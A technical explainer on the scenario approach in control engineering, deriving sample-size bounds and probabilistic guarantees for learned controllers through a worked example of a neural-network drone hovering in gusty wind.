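# The scenario approach and sampling-based guarantees for learned controllers

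## What does a sampling-based guarantee about a controller say?

The scenario approach is a control engineering method for choosing a design under uncertainty. An engineer draws a finite random sample of the conditions the design may meet, chooses a design that works on the sample, and applies a theorem that bounds the probability that the design will fail under conditions outside the sample. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced the method in the mid-2000s for optimization problems with infinitely many constraints. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) works through its use on standard control problems. Engineers now apply the same reasoning to controllers trained by machine learning, whose behaviour is hard to analyse mathematically.

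A feedback controller, such as a thermostat, repeatedly measures what a system is doing and computes a command. Engineers call the controller and the system running together the closed loop, since each affects the other. A slightly wrong command moves the system somewhere slightly unexpected, and the next command starts from there, so small errors can die out or build up. Tests therefore need to cover whole runs, not just individual commands.

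A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets. It can serve as a controller if it takes measurements as input and outputs commands. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports that flight engineers have worked on such controllers since the 1990s. NASA and Boeing ran a ten-year programme on a modified F-15B fighter, and between 2006 and 2008 they flew it with a network that adjusted itself in flight. The network improved pitch control in tests of structural damage, but the gains were smaller with faults in the control surfaces, and the aircraft sometimes went into roll oscillations. One aim of NASA's next project, in 2009, was to verify such controllers.

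### A drone in gusts

Suppose a neural network flies a small four-rotor drone that has to hover over a landing pad for ten seconds in gusty wind. Such controllers can be very small. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a network with 2,084 parameters that turns position, attitude, velocities and its own last output into four motor commands, and flew it outdoors in gusts of up to 10 m/s. The simulated drone in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (Al Tasim and Sun, 2026) updates its commands 100 times a second, which would make 1,000 updates in the ten-second flight.

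A scenario δ is one sampled realization of everything uncertain. For the drone, it consists of an initial state, described by 12 numbers (three each for position, velocity, tilt and rotation rate), and a gust record, with three wind components at each of 1,000 instants. One scenario is therefore a list of 3,012 numbers. If sensor noise mattered, δ would include it too. The design x is whatever the engineer can choose, which may be all the network's parameters or only a few gains. Together, x and δ determine the flight, which a simulator can compute. Suppose the drone must stay within one metre of its target. Let f(x, δ) be its largest distance from the target during the flight, minus one metre. The controller x fails on δ when f(x, δ) > 0.

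One flight is one scenario, however many time steps it has. The wind at 3.01 seconds is nearly the same as the wind at 3.00 seconds, so a thousand time steps from one flight provide far less evidence than a thousand separate flights. Campi and colleagues counted scenarios this way in 2009, when they designed a feedback controller using sampled disturbance records, and *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) also treats a whole disturbance trajectory as one scenario.

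Gust records can be measured or generated. *WAND* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for flying drones among obstacles in wind, generates them. Gusts arrive at random, on average one every five seconds, or two in a ten-second flight. Each lasts two to eight seconds, peaks at 7.5 to 15 m/s and blows in a random direction. The simulator picks a new wind at the start of every training flight.

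### From every gust to most gusts

The strictest demand on the drone is a robust constraint, which must hold in every case:

f(x, δ) ≤ 0 for every δ in Δ,

where Δ is the set of all scenarios under consideration. No drone can meet this if Δ contains arbitrarily strong winds, since its motors have a maximum thrust. Even with a limit on the wind there are infinitely many constraints, and Campi and colleagues point out that optimization under infinitely many constraints is often computationally intractable, even when each constraint is easy to handle alone. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *Variable Robustness Control*, add a practical objection: a design that guards against the very worst case often performs poorly, and many users would accept a 99% guarantee in place of a 100% one if they got noticeably better performance for it.

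To relax the demand, assume that scenarios follow a probability distribution P. The violation probability, or risk, of a controller is then

V(x) = P{δ : x fails on δ},

the probability that it breaks its requirement on a newly drawn scenario. A chance constraint is the requirement V(x) ≤ ε, where the risk level ε is a number that the engineer picks. With ε = 0.01, the drone may leave its one-metre zone in at most one flight in a hundred, on average.

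Whether that is good depends on what counts as a flight. An hour of hovering contains 360 ten-second stretches. If each were an independent draw with V(x) = 0.01, the chance of at least one failure would be about 97%.

An engineer who doesn't know P can't compute V(x) exactly, so she draws N scenarios and requires only that f(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N. The theory assumes that these draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no draw affects another and all come from the same P as future flights. Many sound test campaigns don't meet this assumption. Al Tasim and Sun compared their learned controller with a conventional one on 225 matched simulated flights, and the learned one followed its path more closely in all of them. The flights formed a fixed grid of trajectories, wind speeds and turbulence levels, with three random seeds for each combination. A grid is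 a sensible way to compare two controllers, but it is not a random sample of weather, so the result does not give a bound on a violation probability.

### Two probabilities in one sentence

Guarantees of this kind nearly always take the same form: with confidence 1 − β, the violation probability is at most ε. In symbols,

Pᴺ{V(x\*) ≤ ε} ≥ 1 − β,

where x\* is the controller that the design procedure returns from the N sampled flights, and Pᴺ is the probability that governs the N independent draws together. There are two probabilities here, and they concern different random events.

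The inner probability, V(x\*), is the probability that the finished controller fails on one new flight. The outer probability is over the sample of flights used to design the controller. A different sample would have produced a different controller with a different violation probability, so V(x\*) is random before the draw. If a thousand teams each drew their own N flights and designed their own drone controller, with β = 0.001, on average at most one team would end up with a controller whose violation probability exceeds ε. That team would have drawn an unrepresentative sample (in the extreme case, the same gust N times over), and might not be able to tell from its data. Campi and colleagues refer to a "bad set" of samples, for which the theorem gives no conclusion. The confidence parameter β is an upper bound on the probability of drawing a sample in that set.

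β therefore describes the procedure, because once a team has its controller, V(x\*) is a fixed number, either below ε or above it. Combining the two levels of probability gives a single bound on failure. The probability that a new design exercise followed by one new flight ends in failure is at most ε + β. Engineers like to make β as small as 10⁻¹⁰ because it then adds almost nothing to this bound.

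They can afford to. Consider the easiest case, a holdout test, in which the controller is fixed beforehand and the engineer tries it on fresh scenarios. If its violation probability is really above ε, it passes one random flight with probability below 1 − ε, and N flights in a row with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. Every additional clean flight shrinks the chance of being fooled by the same factor. Setting (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β and solving for N gives these numbers:

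| Risk level ε | Confidence parameter β | Flights needed, all without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 688 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,375 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,292 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻³ | 6,905 |

Making β ten million times smaller requires a little over three times as many flights, while making ε ten times smaller requires ten times as many. The tenfold increase is unavoidable because an event that happens once in ten thousand flights usually does not show up in a thousand. A controller chosen using the sampled flights needs more of them than one fixed in advance, but the number needed still depends on β only through its logarithm. In one worked example, Campi and colleagues tuned a noise compensator with three design variables, and 5,206 samples were enough for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰.

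When β is tiny, an engineer can also choose among several controllers after seeing their results and still have high confidence in the chosen one's bound. If the engineer produces twenty controllers, each with its own bound at β = 10⁻¹⁰, and picks one after looking at them all, the probability that its bound is wrong is at most 20 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021) illustrate the two layers with a simulation in *The scenario approach*. They predicted the severity of a disease from a simple measurement by fitting the narrowest straight band that contained all of 100 sampled patients. The band has three adjustable numbers, and it fails on a new patient who falls outside it. They repeated the exercise 1,000 times with fresh patients. Because they had built the distribution themselves, they could compute each band's true violation probability. It varied from run to run around a theoretical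 mean of 3/101, or about 3%, and never exceeded 11%. The exact probability of exceeding 11% was 0.000773, which is the β for ε = 0.11 in this problem.

Then they changed the distribution of patients and ran everything again. The bands became much narrower, but the violation probabilities followed exactly the same distribution as before. This exact agreement occurs only in a special class of problems. The upper bound holds in general, and it is called "distribution-free" because it holds for any P. The engineer needs P to exist and needs samples from it, but does not need to know its formula or even its rough shape.

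V is a probability under P, so if the gusts come from a simulator, the bound applies to the simulator's gusts. The standard winds that Tang and colleagues generate are uniform in space, with no wakes behind obstacles, so a bound computed from them would cover only flights in that kind of wind. P also need not describe frequencies. Campi and colleagues allow it to express how much importance the designer attaches to different cases. If engineers sample drone masses uniformly from a range because they have no better distribution, ε measures a share of that range rather than a crash rate.

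### Which flights fail, and how badly

A bound on V limits the total probability of the failing scenarios but not where they lie, so they may all be close together.

Suppose one flight in a thousand meets a sharp downdraft, and the controller fails in every downdraft but never otherwise. Its violation probability is 0.001, a tenth of the ε = 0.01 limit. By the table above, 688 clean test flights justify the claim ε = 0.01 with β = 10⁻³. The probability that 688 random flights include no downdraft is 0.999⁶⁸⁸, or about 50%. The engineer therefore has about an even chance of seeing no failures in testing and giving a correct guarantee for a drone that fails in every downdraft. An operator with 10,000 flights a day would see about ten failures a day.

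More generally, if a certain kind of wind has probability p, the bound V(x) ≤ ε implies that the failure rate in that wind is at most ε/p. For a wind that occurs in a tenth of flights, ε = 0.01 guarantees only that the drone fails in at most 10% of those flights. If the wind is rarer than ε, the ratio is greater than one and the bound doesn't limit the failure rate in that wind. In the extreme case, a single initial state has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so the drone could always fail from that state without changing V(x).

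Real controllers do show this lopsidedness. Tang and colleagues tested a simpler variant of their system that compensates for the wind but ignores it when choosing a path. In one fixed obstacle course with a 7.5 m/s crosswind, the variant reached the goal in 12 of 20 simulated trials. With the same wind from the opposite side, it crashed in all 20. The full system succeeded in every trial with the wind from either side. In the randomized tests, averaged over twelve wind settings, the variant trailed the full system by only 8.3 percentage points.

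V also measures how often failures occur, regardless of their severity. Drifting two centimetres too far adds as much to V as hitting the ground. Tracking errors can vary considerably in size. In Al Tasim and Sun's comparison, the conventional controller had a typical error of 0.65 m in mean winds of 4 m/s and 2.74 m in winds of 12 m/s. An engineer who cares about severity has to include it in the requirement, for instance by bounding the probabilities of a crash and a drift separately.

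Any such extra requirement needs its own bound. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, distinguish the requirement that guided the design from those a user adds afterwards, such as stability with a set margin when the design required only stability. The basic scenario theorem covers the first kind. For the second, they derive a bound from the same data, without new test flights. This bound is looser when the finished controller fails the added requirement in more of the original scenarios. A drone designed only to stay within its metre could get a second bound, for example on the probability that its motors reach full thrust.

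## How was robustness checked by random sampling before scenario optimization?

Researchers began using random sampling in robust control in the 1990s, mostly to test existing controllers. They usually wanted to know whether a controller works for every system in some family. A matrix describes a linear closed loop, which is stable when all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts. A computer can check one matrix almost instantly, but nobody knows an efficient way to decide whether every matrix in a family is stable when each entry may lie anywhere in an interval. *Probabilistic solutions to some NP-hard matrix problems* (Vidyasagar and Blondel, 2001) lists this among several robustness questions that are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Exact methods exist for some of these questions, but their running time can grow exponentially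 with the size of the problem.

Checking a grid of cases has the same defect. Ten values for each of four uncertain parameters give 10,000 combinations, and ten values for each of the 3,012 numbers in a drone scenario give 10³⁰¹².

Engineers can avoid some of this computation by enclosing the true family in a larger, simpler one and proving stability for that. This approach is conservative, since the proof can fail because of systems that never occur. Even an exact worst-case analysis can rule out a large range of parameters because of very few unstable systems. Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, studied a system with four uncertain parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5. The system loses stability when the first parameter equals 0.01, so a box centred on zero that contains only stable systems must stay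 within ±0.01. They drew 4,603 random systems from the full ±0.5 box, which has 6,250,000 times the volume of the smaller one, and found all of them stable. They concluded, with β = 0.01, that unstable systems fill at most 0.1% of the full box.

The larger box still contains the systems whose first parameter is exactly 0.01. They form a slice with no volume, so a random draw has probability zero of landing on it. One sampled system came close, with an eigenvalue whose real part was about −0.000004. Whether to accept the larger box depends on whether the first parameter of the real system could settle near that slice. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, nevertheless argue that probabilistic methods may lead to safer designs than worst-case methods.

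### Testing a fixed controller

Suppose the drone's controller x is fixed and an engineer flies it in N independent scenarios. Let Zᵢ be 1 if flight i fails and 0 otherwise, and let V̂ be the fraction of flights that fail. She wants to know how far V̂ might fall below the true violation probability V. For any t > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P{V − V̂ ≥ η} ≤ e^(−tNη) · (E[e^(t(V−Z))])ᴺ.

Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expectation by e^(t²/8), whatever V is. Setting t = 4η then makes the right-hand side exp(−2Nη²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, so

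P{|V̂ − V| > η} ≤ 2 exp(−2Nη²),

and N ≥ ln(2/β)/(2η²) flights are enough. Control papers often call this the Chernoff bound. To estimate V to within one percentage point with β = 10⁻⁶, the engineer needs 72,544 flights.

That is expensive because the bound has to hold for every possible V, including V = 0.5, where the failure count fluctuates most. A good controller has a V close to zero, where the count fluctuates much less. The holdout test described earlier, in which every flight must succeed, exploits this. Its condition (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β means that this zero-failure test needs

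N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)),

which is 1,375 flights for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. For small ε the requirement grows like 1/ε, whereas Hoeffding's grows like 1/η².

Vidyasagar and Blondel point out that such a test can be wrong only when it returns "yes", meaning that the family is robustly stable. Finding one unstable matrix in a sample from an interval family proves that the family is not robustly stable. If more than a fraction ε of the family is unstable, the test returns "yes" with probability at most β.

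A test with a few failures still gives a bound. The probability of at most k failures in N flights, when each flight fails with probability ε, is the binomial tail

B(N, ε, k) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

where C(N, i) counts the ways to choose which i flights fail. After seeing k failures, the engineer solves B(N, ε, k) = β for ε and reports the solution as her upper bound. This is binomial tail inversion. To see why it works, note that the tail shrinks as ε grows. The reported bound is therefore too low only if B(N, V, k) < β, that is, only if k is so small that a controller with the true V would produce k or fewer failures with probability below β. Such counts together have probability below β. With k = 0 the equation reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ = β, the zero-failure test.

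The difference from Hoeffding's bound is large when failures are rare. For 1,375 flights and β = 10⁻⁶, the upper bounds on V are:

| Failures seen | One-sided Hoeffding bound | Binomial tail inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 1.8% |

Both columns assume a holdout test with N fixed in advance. If the engineer keeps flying until the bound looks good, she is choosing the most favorable of many tests, and her chance of error can exceed β.

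### The worst case among the samples

Often an engineer wants a level of performance to rely on rather than a pass or a fail. An obvious candidate is the worst result in the sample. Khargonekar and Tikku (1996), in *Randomized algorithms for robust control analysis and synthesis have polynomial complexity*, and Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, independently worked out what this number guarantees. Let γ be the largest of f(x, δ₁), …, f(x, δ_N). If N ≥ ln(1/β)/ln(1/(1 − ε)), then with confidence 1 − β,

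P{δ : f(x, δ) > γ} ≤ ε.

The sample size is the same as in the zero-failure test. To see why, let c be the smallest level that f exceeds with probability at most ε. The claim can fail only if γ < c, which requires every sampled value to be below c. Each value is below c with probability at most 1 − ε, so the probability that all N are below c is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. This amounts to a zero-failure test against a limit c that the engineer doesn't know. If the drone's largest drift in 1,375 flights is 0.83 m, she can claim with β = 10⁻⁶ that at most 1% of flights drift further.

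Here γ depends on the data, so choosing it is a design problem with one variable. The next section covers the convex scenario theorem, which extends the result to d variables.

The number of uncertain parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so four parameters and 3,012 parameters need the same N. Sampling needs few samples because its guarantee doesn't cover rare worst cases, and Bai and colleagues caution that γ may still be far below the true maximum. A sample generally has to land near the point where the maximum occurs to get close to it. In an n-dimensional box with sides of length one, the points within 0.05 of an interior maximizer in every coordinate span a tenth of each side, so they fill 10⁻ⁿ of the volume. The number of samples needed to find that region therefore grows exponentially with n.

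### Why choosing a controller is harder

The guarantee no longer holds if the engineer uses the same flights to choose the controller. Suppose she has 1,000 candidates, each with a violation probability of 0.01. Each has about a 0.001 chance of passing all 688 flights, so on average one of them passes. If she picks that one because it passed, its clean record is no evidence that it is better than the others.

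For a finite list of candidates, this can be fixed by adding up the error probabilities, as in the earlier choice among twenty controllers. With n candidates, the probability that at least one bad candidate passes is at most n(1 − ε)ᴺ. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) uses this union bound, including versions that allow some failures. The number of flights needed grows only with the logarithm of n, so a million candidates need 2,750 flights at ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, twice as many as one candidate.

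The logarithm helps less when the controller has many parameters. If each of d parameters can take 100 values, there are 100ᵈ candidates, and the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to d. For the 2,084-parameter network that Eschmann and colleagues flew, the same calculation gives about 956,000 flights. With continuous parameters, the list of candidates is infinite and the union bound gives no guarantee. A sufficiently flexible family could contain a controller that handles the N sampled gust records and crashes in all others.

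### Learning theory as a first answer

In the late 1990s Mathukumalli Vidyasagar applied statistical learning theory, which measures how flexible an infinite family of controllers is. A family shatters a set of scenarios if, for every subset, some controller fails on exactly that subset. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension h is the size of the largest set the family can shatter. Suppose the design is a single gain, and each scenario is a gust that requires at least a certain gain. A gain too low for the milder of two gusts is also too low for the harsher one, so no controller fails only in the milder gust. The family therefore can't shatter two scenarios, and h = 1.

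An infinite family with finite h can produce only a limited number of pass/fail patterns on a finite sample. On N scenarios there are at most (eN/h)ʰ patterns once N ≥ h, where e is Euler's number, compared with 2ᴺ for an unrestricted family. A union bound over patterns can therefore replace the one over controllers. The patterns depend on the sample, so the proof compares it with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, which turns N into 2N. In the version that Vidyasagar and Blondel use, the probability that any controller in the family has |V̂ − V| > η is at most

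4 (2eN/h)ʰ exp(−Nη²/8).

The exponential eventually outweighs the power of N. From then on, the estimates are accurate for all controllers at once, so the engineer can choose among them by any method, and the problem need not be convex. Vidyasagar and Blondel also show that h is finite whenever a finite set of polynomial inequalities determines whether a controller passes, as it does for the stability of a linear system.

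The sample sizes were very large, though. In *A Statistical Learning Theory Approach for Uncertain Linear and Bilinear Matrix Inequalities*, Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues (2013) derived bounds for matrix inequalities, a form in which engineers write many control requirements. With 13 design variables, 10 × 10 matrices, an accuracy of 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁸, estimating every design's risk accurately takes about 37 million scenarios by their formula. A second formula, which covers only designs with no sampled failures, gives about 1.1 million. A holdout test of one finished design would need 1,833. Chamanbaz and colleagues acknowledge that using such bounds directly may have limited practical value.

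Vidyasagar ran into this when he designed a controller with four adjustable parameters for the pitch motion of an aircraft. Koltchinskii, Abdallah and colleagues recount in *Statistical Learning Control of Uncertain Systems* that his theory required 2,619,047 sampled aircraft models at an accuracy of 0.1 and β = 0.01. He used 200 and acknowledged that the guarantee no longer held. Their own method uses the sampled data to check whether the estimates are accurate enough, and it stopped at 66,848 models.

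Both designs picked the best of a random batch of controllers. The worst-case formula applies here too, with controllers in place of gusts, so the best of 51 random controllers is probably better than all but a tenth of the controller space. With only 51 candidates, the union bound with Hoeffding's inequality needs just 497 models. Koltchinskii and colleagues found the same gap in a one-gain example, where learning theory required 199,862 models and the union bound 433. In these examples, many of the models that learning theory required were needed only to guarantee accuracy for controllers that nobody tried.

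However, random search suits only controllers with few parameters. Koltchinskii and colleagues consider a 100-dimensional ball of radius one with the best design at the centre. Even 10²⁰ random points would almost certainly all lie more than 0.25 from the centre. The best tenth of such a space can still contain mostly poor controllers.

### Designing and testing in turns

Sequential algorithms repeat the simple holdout test until a candidate passes. The engineer produces a candidate by any method, tests it on fresh scenarios, and improves it if it fails. The guarantee comes from the test, so it doesn't depend on how she found the candidate. Early versions updated the design with gradient steps or with geometric methods that cut away unpromising regions.

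She does have to pay for repeated attempts. Alamo and colleagues divide β among the rounds so that the shares add up to no more than β, for example by giving round k a share of 6β/(π²k²). If a candidate must pass without failure, round k then needs

Mₖ = ⌈(1/ε) ln(π²k²/(6β))⌉

new flights. At ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶ this comes to 1,432 flights in the first round, 1,892 in the tenth and 2,353 in the hundredth. Ten rounds use about 17,300 flights in total, because each round needs a fresh sample. The number of design variables doesn't enter the formula, which makes the approach attractive for large controllers, including neural networks.

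The engineer gives up any assurance that the loop will end. Suppose even the best possible controller has V = 0.005, half the permitted risk. It would pass the first zero-failure round with probability below one in a thousand, and later rounds are stricter. Alamo and colleagues therefore allow some failures but require more flights. A first round that allows up to 50 failures needs 10,215 flights, and the same controller would pass it nearly half the time.

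A later hybrid limits the number of rounds. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty*, begin with a small scenario program, test its solution on fresh samples and enlarge the program after each failed test. If no candidate passes, the last round solves a full-size program, and the convex scenario theorem provides the guarantee without a further test. An early pass saves a lot of optimization, but in the worst case the procedure takes more computation than solving the full program at the start.

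## How many samples does a convex design need?

Calafiore and Campi (2005) proved the first version of the convex scenario theorem in *Uncertain convex programs*. Unlike the bounds from statistical learning theory, the theorem covers only the optimal design, so it holds even for families whose VC dimension is infinite. But it requires the design problem to be convex.

### The convex scenario program

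A scenario program looks for the cheapest design that works in all N sampled scenarios:

minimize cᵀx over x in X, subject to f(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

Here x is a list of d numbers, the cost cᵀx is a weighted sum of those numbers, and X is the set of designs the engineer will consider. The program is convex if X is a convex set and f(x, δ) is a convex function of x for each fixed δ. So if two designs work in a scenario, any weighted average of them does too. f can depend on δ in any way.

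A hovering drone can fit this description if it stays close enough to hover for its equations of motion to be roughly linear. Suppose its command is a sum of nine preset responses to recent gusts, each multiplied by a gain the engineer chooses. For a given gust record, the drone's position at each instant is a constant plus a weighted sum of the gains, so its largest distance from the target is a convex function of the gains. Ordinary feedback usually destroys this convexity because the gains multiply a measured position that already depends on them, which introduces products of gains.

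To make the drone drift as little as possible, the engineer adds a variable h, the drift limit, and minimizes it subject to drift(x, δᵢ) ≤ h in every sampled flight. This is a scenario min-max problem because it minimizes the worst sampled drift. The nine gains and h give d = 10. With no gains to choose, d would be 1 and the problem would reduce to the zero-failure test, with the largest sampled drift as the limit.

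The theorem also assumes that every possible sample leaves a region of workable designs, which is always true here because h can be made larger, and that exactly one design is optimal. If several designs tie, the engineer can pick one by a fixed rule, such as taking the one with the smallest norm.

In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that under these assumptions

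Pᴺ{V(x\*) > ε} ≤ Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

The right-hand side is B(N, ε, d − 1), the binomial tail from holdout testing. A design with d variables that works in all N of its own sampled flights therefore gets the same bound as a fixed controller that fails in d − 1 of N fresh flights. For example, a design with ten variables tuned on the data gets the same bound as a fixed controller with nine failures in a holdout test of the same size.

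Alamo and colleagues point out that the result applies only to the optimal solution, not to every design that satisfies the sampled constraints. If a solver stops early at a design that satisfies those constraints but isn't optimal, the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

### At most d scenarios hold the design in place

The proof starts with support constraints, the sampled constraints whose removal changes the optimal solution. A convex program with d variables has at most d of them, however many scenarios it contains. For example, if a single gain must be large enough for every gust, only the most demanding gust determines the smallest gain that works.

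For larger d, suppose that d + 1 constraints were all support constraints. Removing the k-th would then allow a design xₖ that has a lower objective value than x\* and satisfies every constraint except the k-th. We can pick a point near x\* on the segment from x\* to each xₖ so that all d + 1 points have the same objective value, slightly below the optimum. By convexity, the k-th point satisfies every constraint except possibly the k-th. All the points lie in the set of designs with that objective value, which has d − 1 dimensions.

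By Radon's theorem, any d + 1 points in d − 1 dimensions can be split into two groups whose weighted averages have a point in common. For any constraint k, the k-th stopping point belongs to one group, so every point in the other group satisfies constraint k. The common point is a weighted average of those points, so it satisfies constraint k too. The common point therefore satisfies every constraint with a lower objective value than the optimum, which is impossible. Calafiore and Campi reach the same contradiction by removing one dimension at a time.

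### Leaving out one flight at a time

If the engineer has N + 1 flights, she can set one aside, design with the other N, and check whether the design fails in the flight she set aside. She can then repeat this for each flight.

If the design passes, it is also optimal for all N + 1 flights together, and putting the missing flight back changes nothing. If it fails, putting the flight back changes the design, so that flight is a support constraint of the full program. There are at most d support constraints, so at most d of the N + 1 checks fail. Each check has the same probability of failure, which is the expected risk of a design based on N flights. Hence

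E[V(x\*)] ≤ d/(N + 1).

This bounds the average over samples, but the engineer wants confidence in the one sample she has. Calafiore and Campi used Markov's inequality, which gives P{V > ε} ≤ E[V]/ε and leads to N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1. The factor 1/β makes N very large when β is small. In an example with two design variables and ε = β = 0.01, they needed 19,999 sampled constraints, while the 2008 formula requires 662. A standard linear programming routine still solved the problem easily. Its optimal objective value was −1.5594, slightly better than the −1.5590 of a design that satisfies every constraint.

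A year later the two authors published a bound that depends on β only through its logarithm, in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006). They applied it to control problems whose fully robust versions are NP-hard. One way to see where the bound comes from is to treat the program as a set of hidden holdout tests. Any d flights determine a design, and the other N − d flights are fresh tests of it. If its risk exceeds ε, it passes them all with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. Adding this up over all groups of d flights gives

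Pᴺ{V(x\*) > ε} ≤ C(N, d)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ.

The 2006 bound on the error probability can be far too large. Campi and Garatti considered the three-variable problem of finding the narrowest straight band that contains 1,650 random points. At ε = 0.01 the bound is 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The true probability is about 10⁻⁵.

### From the average to the whole distribution

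They removed this slack by first studying fully supported problems, which have exactly d support constraints with probability one. The narrowest band is an example, since three points always fix it. The smallest circle around a set of points also has three variables but is not fully supported, because two points at opposite ends of a diameter can fix it.

In a fully supported problem with m scenarios, where m is at least d, exactly one group of d scenarios supports the solution. Because the scenarios are drawn i.i.d., each of the C(m, d) groups has probability 1/C(m, d) of being the supporting group.

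The same probability can also come from a design based on the first d scenarios alone. Let α be the risk of that design. The first d scenarios support the full problem exactly when their design works in all the other m − d, which happens with probability (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ. If F is the probability distribution of α, then

∫₀¹ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ dF(α) = 1/C(m, d) for every m ≥ d.

Only the distribution F(α) = αᵈ satisfies all these equations. It doesn't depend on the gusts or the drone, so the theorem is distribution-free. It also shows how poor a design from very few scenarios can be. If an engineer fits ten variables to ten scenarios in a fully supported problem, the risk is below one half with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

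For N scenarios, adding up over the possible support groups gives

Pᴺ{V(x\*) > ε} = C(N, d) ∫ from ε to 1 of (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ d αᵈ⁻¹ dα,

and repeated integration by parts turns the right-hand side into the binomial tail. The risk follows a Beta distribution with parameters d and N − d + 1. Its mean is d/(N + 1), so the leave-one-out bound is exact here as well. Nobody can improve the general formula without using some further property of the problem.

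Other convex problems may have fewer than d support constraints. For these, Campi and Garatti grow a ball around the optimal design until it touches enough constraints to bring the total to d. Every scenario in which the design fails also rules out part of the ball, so the design's risk is no larger than the ball's, and the earlier argument applies to the ball. In degenerate cases, where the ball still has too few support constraints, they shift the constraints by small random amounts and then let the shifts shrink to zero. Calafiore (2010), in *Random Convex Programs*, proves the result differently, by giving every scenario a random label and adding the highest-labelled scenarios to the support group until it reaches full size.

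### The drone's ten variables

The drone example uses d = 10, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. The smallest N for which B(N, 0.01, 9) is at most 10⁻⁶ is 3,260, which a computer finds almost instantly. The expected risk of the resulting design is at most 10/3,261, or 0.31%, which is less than a third of the certified 1%.

Closed formulas are handy for rough planning, and a short argument produces several of them. Choose any number a > 1 and multiply the i-th term of the binomial tail by aᵈ⁻¹⁻ⁱ, which is at least one. Then extend the sum to i = N. By the binomial theorem,

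B(N, ε, d − 1) ≤ aᵈ⁻¹ (1 − ε + ε/a)ᴺ.

Alamo and colleagues deduce that it is enough to have

N ≥ (1/ε) · a/(a − 1) · (ln(1/β) + (d − 1) ln a).

With a = 2, rounding (d − 1) ln 2 up to d gives N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d). Assif, Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario Approach for Minmax Optimization with Emphasis on the Nonconvex Case*, quote this version from the 2009 survey by Campi and colleagues. Setting a equal to Euler's number e reduces the leading factor from 2 to about 1.58. For the drone, the formulas give:

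| Formula | Flights needed |
|---|---|
| d/(εβ) − 1, from the expected risk | 999,999,999 |
| C(N, d)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ ≤ β | 8,934 |
| (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) | 4,764 |
| (1/ε)(d − 1 + ln(1/β) + √(2(d − 1) ln(1/β))) | 3,859 |
| (1.58/ε)(ln(1/β) + d − 1), with a = e | 3,610 |
| B(N, ε, d − 1) ≤ β, the exact tail | 3,260 |

Even the best choice of a, which is about 3.9 here, gives 3,506. The common formula with the factor 2 gives 46% more flights than necessary. That hardly matters if a flight is a quick simulation, but it does if each one uses a measured gust record.

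The three inputs affect N very differently. Changing one at a time in the exact formula gives:

| Change | Flights needed |
|---|---|
| None (ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶, d = 10) | 3,260 |
| ε = 0.005 | 6,531 |
| β = 10⁻⁹ | 4,158 |
| d = 20 | 4,868 |
| d = 1 | 1,375 |

Halving ε roughly doubles the number of flights. In Campi and Garatti's table, for d = 10 and β = 10⁻⁵, N rises from 285 at ε = 0.1 to 29,513 at ε = 0.001. Making β a thousand times smaller adds 28%. Doubling d from 10 to 20 adds about half, because when d is this small, much of the sample is needed to reach the required confidence. That share shrinks as d grows, and N approaches d/ε. With 10,000 variables and ε = 0.01, N is about 1.05 million.

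An engineer with a fixed amount of data can solve the same equation for ε. With only 1,000 gust records, the bound for the ten-variable design is about 3.2%.

### What the optimal drift limit means

Solving the min-max problem gives both the gains and the drift limit h\*. The guarantee is that at most a fraction ε of flights will drift further than h\*, as with the largest sampled drift of a fixed controller.

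The sampled optimum can never exceed the best achievable worst case, because it takes only some of the scenarios into account. Assif and colleagues give an example in which it stays well below. Their cost is x‖θ‖ − ‖θ‖², where x is a design variable between 0 and 1, θ is a list of n random numbers between −1 and 1, and ‖θ‖ is the largest of their absolute values. The best achievable worst case is zero. With n = 20 and a million scenarios, the sampled optimum was still about 0.25 too low, because the worst case occurs when all twenty numbers are near zero and none of the million draws came close to that.

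The risk bound is still correct in this example. There are two variables, x and the cost limit, so with β = 10⁻⁶ fewer than two scenarios in 100,000 have a cost above the sampled optimum.

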